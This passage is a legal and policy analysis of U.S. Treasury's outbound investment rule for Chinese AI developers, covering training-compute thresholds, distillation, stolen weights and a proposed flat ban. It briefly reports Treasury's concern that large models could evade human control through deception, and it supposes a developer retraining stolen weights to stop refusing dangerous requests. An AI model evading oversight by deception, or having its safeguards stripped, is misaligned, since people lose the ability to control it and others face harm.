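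This definition matters for the many companies, possibly including Manus, that build products on other people's models. A start-up whose travel-booking app sends questions to an unmodified model isn't developing an AI system for these purposes, even though the app is an AI system under the broad definition. If the start-up fine-tunes the model (trains it further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset) and sells the result, it probably is developing one.

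The rule exempts companies that customise, configure or fine-tune someone else's model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial use. A Chinese insurer could fine-tune a model to help its own staff with claims without becoming a covered company, but it would lose the exemption if it licensed that model to other insurers. The exemption doesn't apply to military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance uses, or to digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control. Ordinary cybersecurity isn't excluded, so a bank can fine-tune a model to defend its own network.

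The company must be doing listed work at the time of the deal, and past work that has really ended doesn't count. But the U.S. Department of the Treasury treats development as an attribute of the business, so a company doesn't have to be training a model when the investor signs. Pausing work to raise money and resuming afterwards doesn't exempt it. A start-up that has trained nothing yet may also be covered if it is raising American money specifically to train a large model.

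### Counting the operations

Part 850 sets its thresholds in operations but gives no formula for counting them. The earlier approximation of six operations per weight per token can be refined to

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

"Parameters" is another word for weights. For each token, the model uses each active weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per active weight.

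The word "active" matters because most leading Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts. Much of the network is divided into sub-networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. The rule counts the operations used in training, so weights that are not used for a given token add nothing to the count for that token.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^24. This is more than thirty times the reporting threshold and about a third of the threshold for the ban, so on compute alone an investment would be reportable. An investor who mistakenly used the model's total of 671 billion parameters would get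 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the deal was banned.

DeepSeek's newer models are closer to the threshold for the ban. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 24 April 2026. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens for V4-Flash, which works out to about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the threshold.

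That total covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist versions in fields such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to imitate them. The threshold applies to all the compute that goes into a system, so this later training counts too. V4-Pro would exceed the threshold if the later training took more than about 3 × 10^23 operations, the equivalent of pre-training on one trillion more tokens.

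V4-Pro's training probably exceeded the 10^25-operation threshold. DeepSeek built its earlier reasoning model, R1, by training V3 further, and Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10^24 operations for R1 against 3.4 × 10^24 for V3. That difference is twice the gap between the 9.7 × 10^24 estimate for V4-Pro and the threshold. The formula behind that estimate also omits some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, and V4-Pro can handle texts of a million tokens. An American investor would be unwise to rely on the estimate to treat an investment in DeepSeek as reportable rather than prohibited. Pointing to V4-Flash wouldn't help, because the investor would be buying a share of the company, which develops both models.

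Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2, a model with 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). That training took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. For Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, Moonshot trained the base version of K2 on another 15 trillion tokens, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The two runs together come to about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, so K2.5 is reportable. The second run alone accounts for about half of that total.

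Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, is much bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters in total (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). According to SemiAnalysis, it has 896 ordinary experts, 16 of which are active at a time, and two shared ones. If all the experts are the same size and every token also passes through the shared ones, each token uses at least 2% of the weights, or about 56 billion. K3 would then cross 10^25 operations at about 30 trillion training tokens. K2.5 was trained on slightly more than that across its two runs and V4-Pro on 33 trillion, so K3 is probably in the banned category, though this is a rough estimate.

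| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Investment, on compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24, pre-training only | Reportable |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Reportable |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion over two runs | 5.9 × 10^24 | Reportable |
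| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24, pre-training only | Probably banned |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | At least 56 billion (estimate) | 30 trillion (assumed) | 10^25 or more | Probably banned |

Chinese developers had probably passed the rule's compute threshold before 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, though it labels the estimate speculative. Americans can still buy Alibaba's shares because the company is publicly traded.

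A deal can also be banned when training compute alone would only make it reportable. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, took 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train, which would make an investment in Zhipu reportable. But the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, and Part 850 bans otherwise reportable deals with companies on that list.

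### When one model learns from another

A developer could try to stay under a threshold by training several small models and combining them, or by training a new model on what an older one has learned. One commenter asked the U.S. Department of the Treasury to confirm that the thresholds apply to the combined compute in such cases, and Treasury agreed. If a system combines several smaller models, the investor adds up the compute used to train each one and to combine them. If a developer trains a model by transferring knowledge from another, the total "would include the computing power required to train both models".

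Distillation transfers knowledge from one model to another, so this aggregation rule greatly affects small companies. Suppose the Beijing developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters, all active, on 5 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12), or 2.4 × 10^23 operations, and costs about $340,000 at the chip prices used earlier. This model alone would make an investment in the company reportable.

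Now suppose that much of the training data consisted of answers from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Adding the Beijing developer's own computation brings the total to about 2.12 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold, so the New York fund can't invest, even though OpenAI did 99% of the counted computation.

The result depends much more on the choice of teacher than on the student's size. If the developer had instead used answers from gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, the total would be about 5.1 × 10^24 operations, since Epoch AI puts that model at 4.9 × 10^24, and the investment would stay reportable. Training a student with one billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^21 operations, far below the reporting threshold, but distilling it from GPT-4 would move it from outside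 the rule into the banned category.

The rule also affects companies that build on open Chinese models. If a start-up fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 and sells the result, its total includes the 3.3 × 10^24 operations DeepSeek used to train the model, so an investment in the start-up is reportable even if the fine-tuning cost only a few hundred dollars. A start-up that builds on V4-Pro probably inherits a total above 10^25, which would bar Americans from investing in it.

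For the end-use categories, Treasury wants investors to assess each version of a model separately, because a later version may have a different purpose. For the compute threshold, the total for a derived version includes the compute used to train the original. NVIDIA lists a version called DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which came out in August 2026 and has the same 49 billion active parameters as V4-Pro. If DeepSeek derived it from V4-Pro, and V4-Pro was somehow below the threshold in April, a modest amount of further training would have put the August version above it.

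The preamble doesn't specify how much knowledge has to pass between the models. A developer that trains its model mainly on GPT-4's answers has clearly based it on a transfer of knowledge. A developer that collects text from the web will pick up some chatbot answers by accident, and counting every chatbot's compute would put most modern language models over the threshold. Treasury's phrase "based on" suggests that stray examples aren't enough, but the rule also has no minimum for the amount of listed work a company does. Investors have little guidance on cases in between, such as a developer that deliberately takes 1% of its training data from GPT-4.

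The legal basis for aggregation is also a little weak. Treasury explained aggregation in the preamble, the commentary published with the final rule, but the regulation itself refers only to a system "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. An investor facing a fine could argue that the operations OpenAI used to train GPT-4 weren't used to train the Beijing developer's model. Treasury would answer that it announced its reading in advance, and that a narrower reading would let developers avoid the thresholds.

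### A model built on stolen weights

The aggregation passage doesn't mention theft, so applying it to stolen weights is an inference. Treasury told investors to count the total compute behind any system "derived from" another, and a model built on stolen weights is derived from the stolen model. The passage doesn't make this count depend on whether the developer had permission.

Suppose the San Francisco developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train its private model and the Beijing developer obtains a copy of the weights. The Beijing developer uses another 10^22 operations to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then sells access to it. Treasury gives removing safeguards as an example of a substantive modification, so the Beijing developer has developed an AI system. If only its own compute counted, it would be well below the reporting threshold. Including the compute used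 to train the original model brings the total slightly above 5 × 10^25, so an American can't invest in the company. The result would be the same if the Beijing developer kept the stolen copy on its own servers and distilled a smaller model from it.

Stealing the weights doesn't by itself put a company in the banned category. If the Beijing developer runs the stolen model unchanged behind a chatbot, it hasn't designed or substantively modified the model, so under the rule's text it is in the same position as the travel-booking start-up that uses someone else's model. Unless it does other listed work, an American could invest without filing a report. The exemption for internal fine-tuning covers "a third-party AI model" and doesn't require a licence, so it could also cover a company that fine-tunes a stolen model to help its own engineers.

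Treasury could dispute this reading by arguing that building a product around a stolen model is a form of development, since the definition of "develop" includes "integration design". But under Part 850, the listed work must be done on the underlying model, which makes the argument difficult.

These results follow from the rule's purpose, which is to restrict investment in companies that make powerful models. Part 850 would treat the Beijing developer the same way if the San Francisco company had published its weights and no one had stolen them. The inherited compute would still count if the Beijing developer modified the model for sale, and an unmodified copy would still be outside the rule.

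### When the investor can't tell where a model came from

A developer that has stolen weights, or distilled a rival's model against the rival's wishes, has a reason to hide it. The rule covers an equity purchase only if the investor knew or had reason to know that the company was covered, so whether it covers an investment in such a developer depends on what else the developer does.

A company may seem to fall outside the rule because it claims to have trained a small model from scratch with 5 × 10^22 operations. If a fund invests after making reasonable checks, including asking whether the company used anyone else's weights or outputs, and the company lied, the fund probably hasn't made a covered transaction. It would have to notify Treasury if it later learned the truth.

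The text is harsher if the fund already knows that the company is covered. Suppose the company truthfully says that it used 5 × 10^24 operations of its own but hides that it started from stolen weights. The fund knows the company does reportable work, so its purchase is a covered transaction. Under Part 850, a covered transaction is prohibited if the company develops a system above 10^25 operations, and that part of the definition doesn't repeat the knowledge requirement. On a strict reading, the fund has unknowingly made a prohibited investment. Treasury says it will look at what an investor knew about "the relevant facts and circumstances", so it might well not fine the fund, but it could still try to force a sale. The fund would also have to correct its notice within 30 days of learning that it was wrong.

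Commenters asked for a safe harbour, meaning a set of checks that would guarantee protection to any investor who completed them, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury declined to create one. Besides getting written assurances, a careful fund might ask for training logs, records of chip use and a list of data sources, and compare them with the compute the company claims to have used.

Good results from little training compute are a weak warning sign that a model learned from a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, a model from the American company xAI, have nearly identical scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, 139.3 and 138.7, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute to train. Either better training methods or learning from a stronger model can produce such a gap, and a fund can't tell which did from test results alone. Unless someone inside the company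 talks or the stronger model's owner recognises its work, the fund will probably leave the compute used to train the stronger model out of its calculation.

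## Whether training compute is a workable test, and the proposed flat ban

Treasury's 2023 notice sorted AI companies only by what their systems were for. Some commenters complained that this could catch civilian products. Others wanted Treasury to cover the most advanced ("frontier") models too, and to define them by technical measurements. Treasury added compute thresholds in its June 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) that July. Treasury proposed to drop the thresholds less than two years after they took effect.

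### Why Treasury chose compute

The Congressional Research Service notes that the government doesn't review deals one at a time, so the New York fund needs a test it can apply itself before closing. Training compute works fairly well. The fund can ask the Beijing developer how many active parameters its model has and how many tokens it trained on, then multiply to estimate the compute. It can even ask a start-up that hasn't trained anything yet about its planned compute, since a company raising money for a large training run will have a budget for chips.

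The alternatives to training compute are harder to use. To measure what a model can do, someone would have to choose the evaluations, run them and decide which score is dangerous, and the developer could hold back its best model. A test based on end use depends on the developer's intentions, which may change soon after the deal closes.

Compute was also a rough guide to ability, because when developers use similar methods and data, the model trained with more operations is usually better. Treasury argued in the Federal Register that models above its proposed thresholds could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. But it gave the same list for all three thresholds it was considering for the ban (10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations), although the highest is 100 times the lowest. Choosing among them was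 therefore partly a judgment about how many companies to cover.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, Treasury was considering a threshold of 10^23 or 10^24 operations, and it asked whether investments in such models should only have to be reported. The final rule uses 10^23 as the threshold for reporting and 10^24 as the threshold for the ban.

By the earlier estimates for five Chinese models, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Kimi K3, a compute threshold of 10^24 would have banned investment in the developers of all five. A threshold of 10^26 would not have banned investment in any of them on compute alone, since even K3 would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to reach it.

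### What compute misses

Treasury suspected in 2024 that a compute test would miss some dangerous models. In the Federal Register, it asked whether the definition should account for specialised models that need less compute because their training data is very good, and for models that someone could retrain to remove their safety features. It also asked about techniques that improve performance in other ways, such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores many sequences of steps and concentrates on the promising ones.

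The final rule dealt with some of this by treating the removal of another model's safeguards as development and counting the original model's compute toward the total. But it has no lower threshold for models trained on unusually good data, apart from the one for biological data, and it doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions.

Later evidence suggests that these gaps are large. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, the models with nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's index, came out within about a month of each other in early 2025. If a Chinese company had trained both, R1 would be reportable, at 40% of the ban's threshold, and Grok 3 would be at about 35 times the threshold. One index can't capture everything a model does, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Still, a test that puts two such similar models so far apart doesn't measure ability very well.

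The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and gpt-oss-120b, a considerably stronger model, in August 2025. By the estimates given earlier, the newer model took less than a quarter as many operations to train. (OpenAI may have used larger models to help train it, and Treasury's aggregation rule would add those in.) Taken at face value, this comparison implies that the compute needed for GPT-4's level of ability halved at least every 14 months or so. At that pace, an ability that took 10^25 operations when Part 850 came into force would take about 3 × 10^24 two years later. There is little doubt that the compute needed is falling, but the rate is very uncertain because it comes from only one comparison.

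Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning raised an experimental version of V3 from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Yet Epoch AI's estimates imply that all the training between V3 and the finished R1 added only about 18% to V3's compute, so an investor looking at compute alone would barely notice the change.

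DeepSeek then had the same experimental model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7% without adding any training compute. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token when it runs, so 64 answers of 10,000 tokens each take about 4.7 × 10^16 operations. Answering a billion questions this way would take 4.7 × 10^25 operations, almost five times the threshold for the ban, but none would count toward it under Part 850.

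It's less clear whether the thresholds count the compute used to write training text when another model wrote it. The commenter who asked about combined compute also asked for confirmation that the thresholds include compute used to "generate inputs" for a system. The Treasury Department (2024) replied with the aggregation rule but didn't directly address compute used to write training text. This matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because much of the work is producing attempts for the program to check. Producing those attempts seems to be part of training, but a developer could argue otherwise.

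The test also depends on figures that developers often don't publish, which is why the earlier estimates for Qwen3-Max, Kimi K3 and the finished V4-Pro are so uncertain. An investor can ask for the missing figures, but a developer that wants American money has a reason to understate them. The investor can usually check the answers only against chip records that the developer also controls.

### The case for keeping a threshold

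The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that they exempt most harmless companies. When it issued the final rule, the Treasury Department said it wanted to avoid broadly capturing companies whose AI was only for "consumer applications or other civilian end uses" with no potential security consequences. A Shanghai company that trains image-recognition software for farmers might use 10^21 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold, so under Part 850 an American could invest in it without notifying the Treasury.

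V3, R1 and Kimi K2.5 are capable models that are below the threshold for the ban but far above the threshold for reporting. If an American buys a private stake in one of their developers, Treasury should at least hear about it.

Treasury can also change the compute thresholds. Lowering the ban's threshold to 10^24 operations would cover all the models just mentioned. It would also cover quite small developers, since that much compute costs about $1.4 million at the chip prices used earlier. And because V3's compute counts toward the total for a company that fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 for sale, Americans could no longer invest in such a company, however little it spent. With that threshold, the aggregation rule alone would come fairly close to a flat ban on investing in companies that adapt leading open Chinese models for sale.

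Updating the threshold also requires Treasury to decide what the threshold is for. Developers use more compute on their best models each year, so a threshold meant to single out the leaders has to rise. But if the purpose is to catch any model able to help with something like a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training methods improve. Treasury's 2024 explanation emphasised dangerous abilities, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Some tests of models' abilities would help, but investors would again have to choose the tests and trust the results.

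Treasury could instead publish a list naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and other developers, so that investors would not have to calculate training compute. Commenters asked for one in 2024. Treasury refused because a list would miss young companies and go out of date, investors might treat any unlisted company as safe, and listed companies might restructure to avoid the rule. These are good reasons not to rely on a list alone, but they are weaker objections to combining a list with a general test, which Part 850 already does by using the Entity List.

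### What the proposal would ban

According to WilmerHale, the October 2026 proposal would bar Americans from investing in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", or "SI system". The exceptions for particular kinds of deal, such as most purchases of listed shares, would remain. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. The name is misleading, since the system doesn't have to be more intelligent than a person or even especially capable. Trump made the change of name in an executive order on 29 September 2026, which Stan reports that Treasury cites for the new term. The law firm Wiley also treats the two terms as synonyms in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

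Rhodium Group says the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Part 850 makes investments in robot control reportable but, as Rhodium Group points out, never defines "control of robotic systems".

Part 850 defines an AI system very broadly, but this does little harm because a company must also meet a compute or end-use test. The breadth of the definition would matter much more without those tests. The table shows how the two rules would treat private stakes in some hypothetical Chinese companies.

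| What the company does | Part 850 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a chatbot with 2 × 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| Trains a reasoning model with 4 × 10^24 operations | Reportable | Banned |
| Develops control software for warehouse robots | Reportable | Banned |
| Trains crop-survey software with 10^21 operations, for farmers only | Not covered | Banned |
| Fine-tunes another company's model for its own insurance staff | Not covered | Depends on whether the internal-use exemption survives |
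| Runs a travel app on another company's unmodified model | Not covered | Depends on what "develops" means |

The last two rows could affect more companies than all the others. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says the proposal keeps "certain definitions and concepts" from the current rule where they fit the new statute. If the final rule keeps the current meaning of "develop", it would not cover a company that only uses somebody else's model. But if writing software around a model counts as developing one, the ban would cover a large share of China's private technology companies. Manus, for example, makes agent software, which Rhodium Group lists as an SI system, but the current meaning of "develop" might still exclude the company if it never modified the underlying models.

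The notice requirement for AI would disappear because every covered AI investment would be banned. The Amidi deal, in which the investor's only mistake was failing to file a form, would be illegal from the start. Treasury would also stop receiving the information in those notices.

According to Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), the proposed $50,000 minimum applies only to reporting. If so, the ban would cover even the smallest AI deals. Inside BCI also reports that investors could still complete deals under binding capital commitments made before the final rule takes effect. This gives funds a reason to sign commitments soon.

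Wiley notes that the proposal isn't retroactive, so a fund that reported a stake in 2025 could presumably keep it, but joining the company's next funding round would be a new investment. Under Part 850, the Treasury Department declined to exempt later rounds, partly because an exemption would let through deals it would otherwise prohibit. If it takes the same view again, existing American investors couldn't join later rounds, and their stakes would shrink as others put in money.

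### Treasury's reasons

Congress didn't require a flat ban. The COINS Act lets the Treasury Secretary set technical parameters for banned and reportable AI, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs*, so Treasury could have kept the compute thresholds or set new ones. Treasury justifies the proposal in general terms, citing Congress's concern about technologies with both civilian and military uses that help an adversary's military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses. That explains why it would restrict AI investment, but not why crop-survey software needs the same treatment as a frontier model.

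Rhodium Group gives a more specific reason, which is that the technology is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify advanced models. The evidence on R1 and Grok 3 supports this. Under a flat ban, investors would also not have to calculate training compute, including the compute behind any model that the target secretly learned from. The ban also fits Treasury's earlier view that an investor's help can't be confined to the harmless parts of a company.

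But the argument that compute is a poor test doesn't by itself justify having no test. Inside BCI reports that the same proposal keeps an end-use limit for quantum sensing, which it would ban only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. Treasury justified that limit in the Federal Register in 2024 by saying that similar technology could have important civilian purposes. That is at least as true of AI. It is also odd that the proposal would treat AI more strictly than basic chips. An American couldn't buy part of a Chinese company that develops a spam filter but could buy part of one that makes basic chips, since on Rhodium Group's account investments in many ordinary Chinese chipmakers would only have to be reported.

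A flat ban is most defensible if Treasury thinks that harmless AI companies can quickly become dangerous ones. The engineers who build crop-survey software could probably build targeting software, and an investor has little control over what they do later. The same argument applies to many engineers outside AI. A lower compute threshold combined with the existing end-use tests would probably cover most of the companies that Treasury worries about and exempt many of the others. Investors would still have to deal with the calculations and uncertain figures described above.

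### Reactions so far

Comments close on 7 December, so most of the public debate has come from lawyers, think tanks and the Chinese government. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted by Wiseman and Tang, welcomed the proposal as a signal that Washington is tracking where American capital goes "and what capabilities it is helping build". He is defending investment screening in general, and his point would apply equally well to a rule with thresholds.

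Investors have asked above all for rules they can follow. The Investment Company Institute, which represents American investment funds, reviewed the first six months of Part 850 and called for "clear, predictable, and operationally feasible rules", according to *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*. The flat ban is clearer than the current rule for anyone considering investing in DeepSeek. It may be less clear for a fund considering a restaurant chain that has built its own demand-forecasting software, because the fund would have to determine whether that software is an SI system.

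This may be why Jason Chipman, a WilmerHale partner who co-wrote the firm's alert, expects the proposal to require "more substantial compliance programs", even though it removes the most technical part of the AI test. WilmerHale expects the extra work to fall on financial institutions as well as funds.

The China specialists at Rhodium Group call the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has otherwise taken a relaxed approach to technology controls. They think companies that took Trump's deal-making with Beijing as permission to form partnerships with Chinese AI firms should reconsider. Wiley's lawyers describe the changes to covered technologies and countries as "modest", though they count the expanded AI restrictions among the most significant. The two assessments differ partly because of perspective. The proposal keeps most of the Part 850 framework that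 lawyers have to work with, but it would greatly increase the number of AI companies that Americans can't invest in.

Rhodium Group also expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls. Without those controls, a European fund with no American managers could buy the stake that the New York fund had to refuse. The Beijing developer would lose one possible investor but might still raise the same amount.

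China's commerce ministry urged the United States on 24 October to abandon the proposal, as *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026) reports. The ministry argued that the proposal discriminates, stretches national security too far and contradicts what the two countries' presidents had agreed, and it reserved the right to take countermeasures. Its objection about national security has more force against a ban on all AI than it had against Part 850, although China has an obvious interest in opposing the rule.

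### What the two tests mean for stolen weights

Neither test requires a fund to ask whether a company has obtained American weights. Under the compute test, however, a fund that follows Treasury's guidance has to ask what other models went into the developer's system, because their compute counts toward the total. A developer that started from a private American model would have to admit it, lie or refuse to answer.

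Under the flat ban, the fund can stop investigating once it learns that the company develops any AI system. It has no legal reason to ask where the model came from. American investors would be barred from funding a developer that modified a stolen model, just as they would be barred from funding one that trained its own. They might still be allowed to invest in a company that ran stolen weights without changing them, if "develop" keeps its current meaning.

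## Intangible benefits: what Treasury fears will travel with the money

Treasury's underlying worry is the same whether it sorts Chinese developers by training compute or bans investment in all of them. In the final rule, it wrote that American investments are "often more valuable than their capital alone" because they can also bring intangible benefits, and it repeated the concern in the background section of its October 2026 proposal. Money alone would be a weaker reason for the rule, since the Beijing developer from the earlier example could get it from a European fund or a Chinese bank.

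### The five benefits

The U.S. Department of the Treasury lists five benefits: a better reputation, managerial assistance, contacts among investors and skilled workers, access to new markets, and help raising more money. These are roughly what a venture capital firm offers any start-up.

Suppose the New York fund has a record of backing companies that later succeeded. If it invests in the Beijing developer, customers, engineers and other investors learn that people who examined the company closely expect it to do well. The company gains this standing as soon as the deal is public, even if the fund does nothing else.

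Managerial assistance usually comes through a board seat and frequent calls. Many founders of AI companies are researchers who have never run a business. A partner at the investing fund might help them recruit a finance chief, set prices, or drop a product that loses money. The fund can also use its network to find customers outside China and engineers who are thinking of leaving larger companies.

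Further financing matters more in AI than in most software. A developer usually can't pay for a much larger training run with what it raised for the last one, so it has to persuade new investors, and a respected existing investor makes that easier.

None of the five items on the list refers to technology such as training methods, code or model weights, though "managerial assistance" might include some technical advice.

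### What research says about investors' help

Economists have studied these benefits for decades, mostly in American start-ups. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. After investing in a company, 87% said they give it strategic guidance, 72% said they introduce it to other investors, 69% said they introduce it to customers, and 46% said they help it hire employees. These answers closely match Treasury's list, but investors have a reason to exaggerate how much they help.

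Founders' choices are better evidence, because founders pay for the help. David Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, studied start-ups that had received competing offers, so he could compare different investors' offers to the same company. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputed investor, and those investors got their shares at a discount of 10–14%. So a founder who could raise money at a $100 million valuation might accept a valuation of $86–90 million from a better-known fund. Hsu's result doesn't show whether the founders got what they paid for.

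*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) used new airline routes to measure the effect of investors' involvement. A new direct flight makes it easier for an investor to visit a company it already owns part of, and airlines don't choose routes because of how one start-up is doing. After a new route shortened the trip, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. This is good evidence that involvement helps companies innovate. The effect is small, but it reflects only somewhat easier visits, so the total effect of having an involved investor could be considerably larger.

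Good investors also pick good companies, which makes their help look more valuable than it is. Morten Sørensen's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (2007) separates the two effects with a statistical model of how investors and companies choose each other. Companies with more experienced investors were more likely to go public, and selection explained almost twice as much of the difference as the investors' influence did.

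If that also holds for Chinese AI companies, they would keep about two-thirds of the apparent advantage of having an experienced American investor even without one, because they were promising anyway. But the studies mostly predate large language models. China also has experienced investors of its own. HSG, an early backer of Manus, was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia until a split announced in 2023, and its partners in China kept their skills and contacts.

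### How the idea shapes the exceptions

The U.S. Department of the Treasury aimed the final rule at investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits" and limited its effect on routine financial activity that it thought unlikely to do so. This explains the exception for publicly traded shares. An American who buys a few hundred of a developer's shares in Hong Kong won't help it hire engineers. The reason for excepting small stakes in investment funds is similar, since those investors rarely deal with the companies in the fund.

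It also explains why an investor in listed shares loses the exception by taking a board seat or other rights beyond ordinary minority protection. McDermott Will & Schulte's *OISP’s publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* notes that this limit applies even to follow-on offerings, in which a listed company sells new shares and receives the money. An American can therefore use the exception to buy new shares from a listed Chinese developer, but not if the purchase also brings a board seat.

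For private companies, coverage under Part 850 doesn't depend on whether the investor will help. The New York fund's purchase of its 10% would be a covered transaction even if the fund promised never to speak to the founders. It would also be covered if the fund bought the shares from an early employee, even though the developer would then receive no money. Covering a purchase from an employee makes most sense if Treasury is worried about the investor as well as the money.

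Formal rights are a reasonable sign of managerial help but a poor sign of the other benefits. A fund doesn't need a board seat to introduce customers. A famous investor who buys 3% of a listed developer may do more for its reputation than an obscure fund with a director on the board, yet the 3% purchase is normally excepted. Treasury probably accepts this because board seats are easier to check than prestige.

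### Advice without a deal

The rule restricts investments that may bring intangible benefits, but not the benefits themselves. If Part 850 bars the New York fund from buying the Beijing developer's shares, a partner at the fund can still advise the founders for free, introduce them to customers in Europe, and recommend engineers.

One commenter on the draft rule saw a legal problem in this for Treasury, arguing that the rule's real purpose was to regulate access to expertise and professional networks, and that this amounted to regulating the sharing of information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for Biden's order, gives the president wide power over transactions involving property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, which includes shares in the Beijing developer. But it doesn't allow the president to regulate the import or export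 of "information or informational materials", with exceptions for material that export-control or espionage laws restrict.

Congress added the exemption in 1988, mainly to keep sanctions from blocking books, films and similar material. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on it to block the first Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on the video app TikTok, because the restrictions would have indirectly regulated informational materials.

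Treasury replied to the commenter that the rule regulates transactions, and that granting access to expertise or professional networks through an American "is not a covered transaction". It also pointed to § 850.503, under which Part 850 doesn't regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the conduct that IEEPA exempts. This protects the partner's advice, but not a purchase of shares that comes with it.

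The reply is legally convenient but awkward, because Treasury justifies the rule largely by the help that investors give, yet says that anyone may give the same help without investing. The best defence is that people rarely help companies they have no stake in. A partner at the New York fund has little reason to spend one day a week on a company in which the fund owns nothing. By removing the stake, the rule removes most of the motive for helping. The defence is weaker for benefits that take little effort, such as an introduction by email.

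The fund could charge for its help instead. Consulting contracts are generally outside the programme, so a cash fee for ordinary advice should be allowed. If the fund took its fee in share options, the deal would be covered, because the options can turn into equity. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's summary of the rule, Americans can also generally take jobs at companies that receive investment. Part 850 wouldn't stop an engineer at the San Francisco developer from resigning to join the Beijing developer.

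Other laws might restrict what that engineer can pass on. Part 850 doesn't alter any other federal authority or licence requirement (§ 850.102, in U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*), so export controls and trade-secret law still apply. It isn't obvious whether a file of model weights would count as "informational material" under IEEPA, but this matters little for the outbound rule, because sending the file to Beijing without an investment isn't a covered transaction.

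### Whether the COINS Act changes this

Congress put the COINS Act's investment restrictions in the Defense Production Act, a separate statute from IEEPA. The information exemption limits only the powers that IEEPA grants, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section, which sets out the transactions the Act covers, has no equivalent exemption. Treasury's new authority is therefore less clearly limited than its authority under IEEPA.

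The Act still starts from a list of deal types, such as equity purchases, certain loans and joint ventures. For these, the law firm Covington (2025) is right to call the Act's definition of a covered transaction "essentially identical" to the one in Part 850. But the Act also lets Treasury add "any other transaction" that contributes to the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber-enabled capabilities of a country of concern. To do so, Treasury has to consult congressional committees and ask for public comment.

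Treasury might use it to cover a contract under which an American company trains the Beijing developer's engineers. Treasury would have more trouble covering free advice, because a conversation isn't a transaction in any ordinary sense. A ban on general business advice would also invite a First Amendment challenge, whichever statute Treasury relied on.

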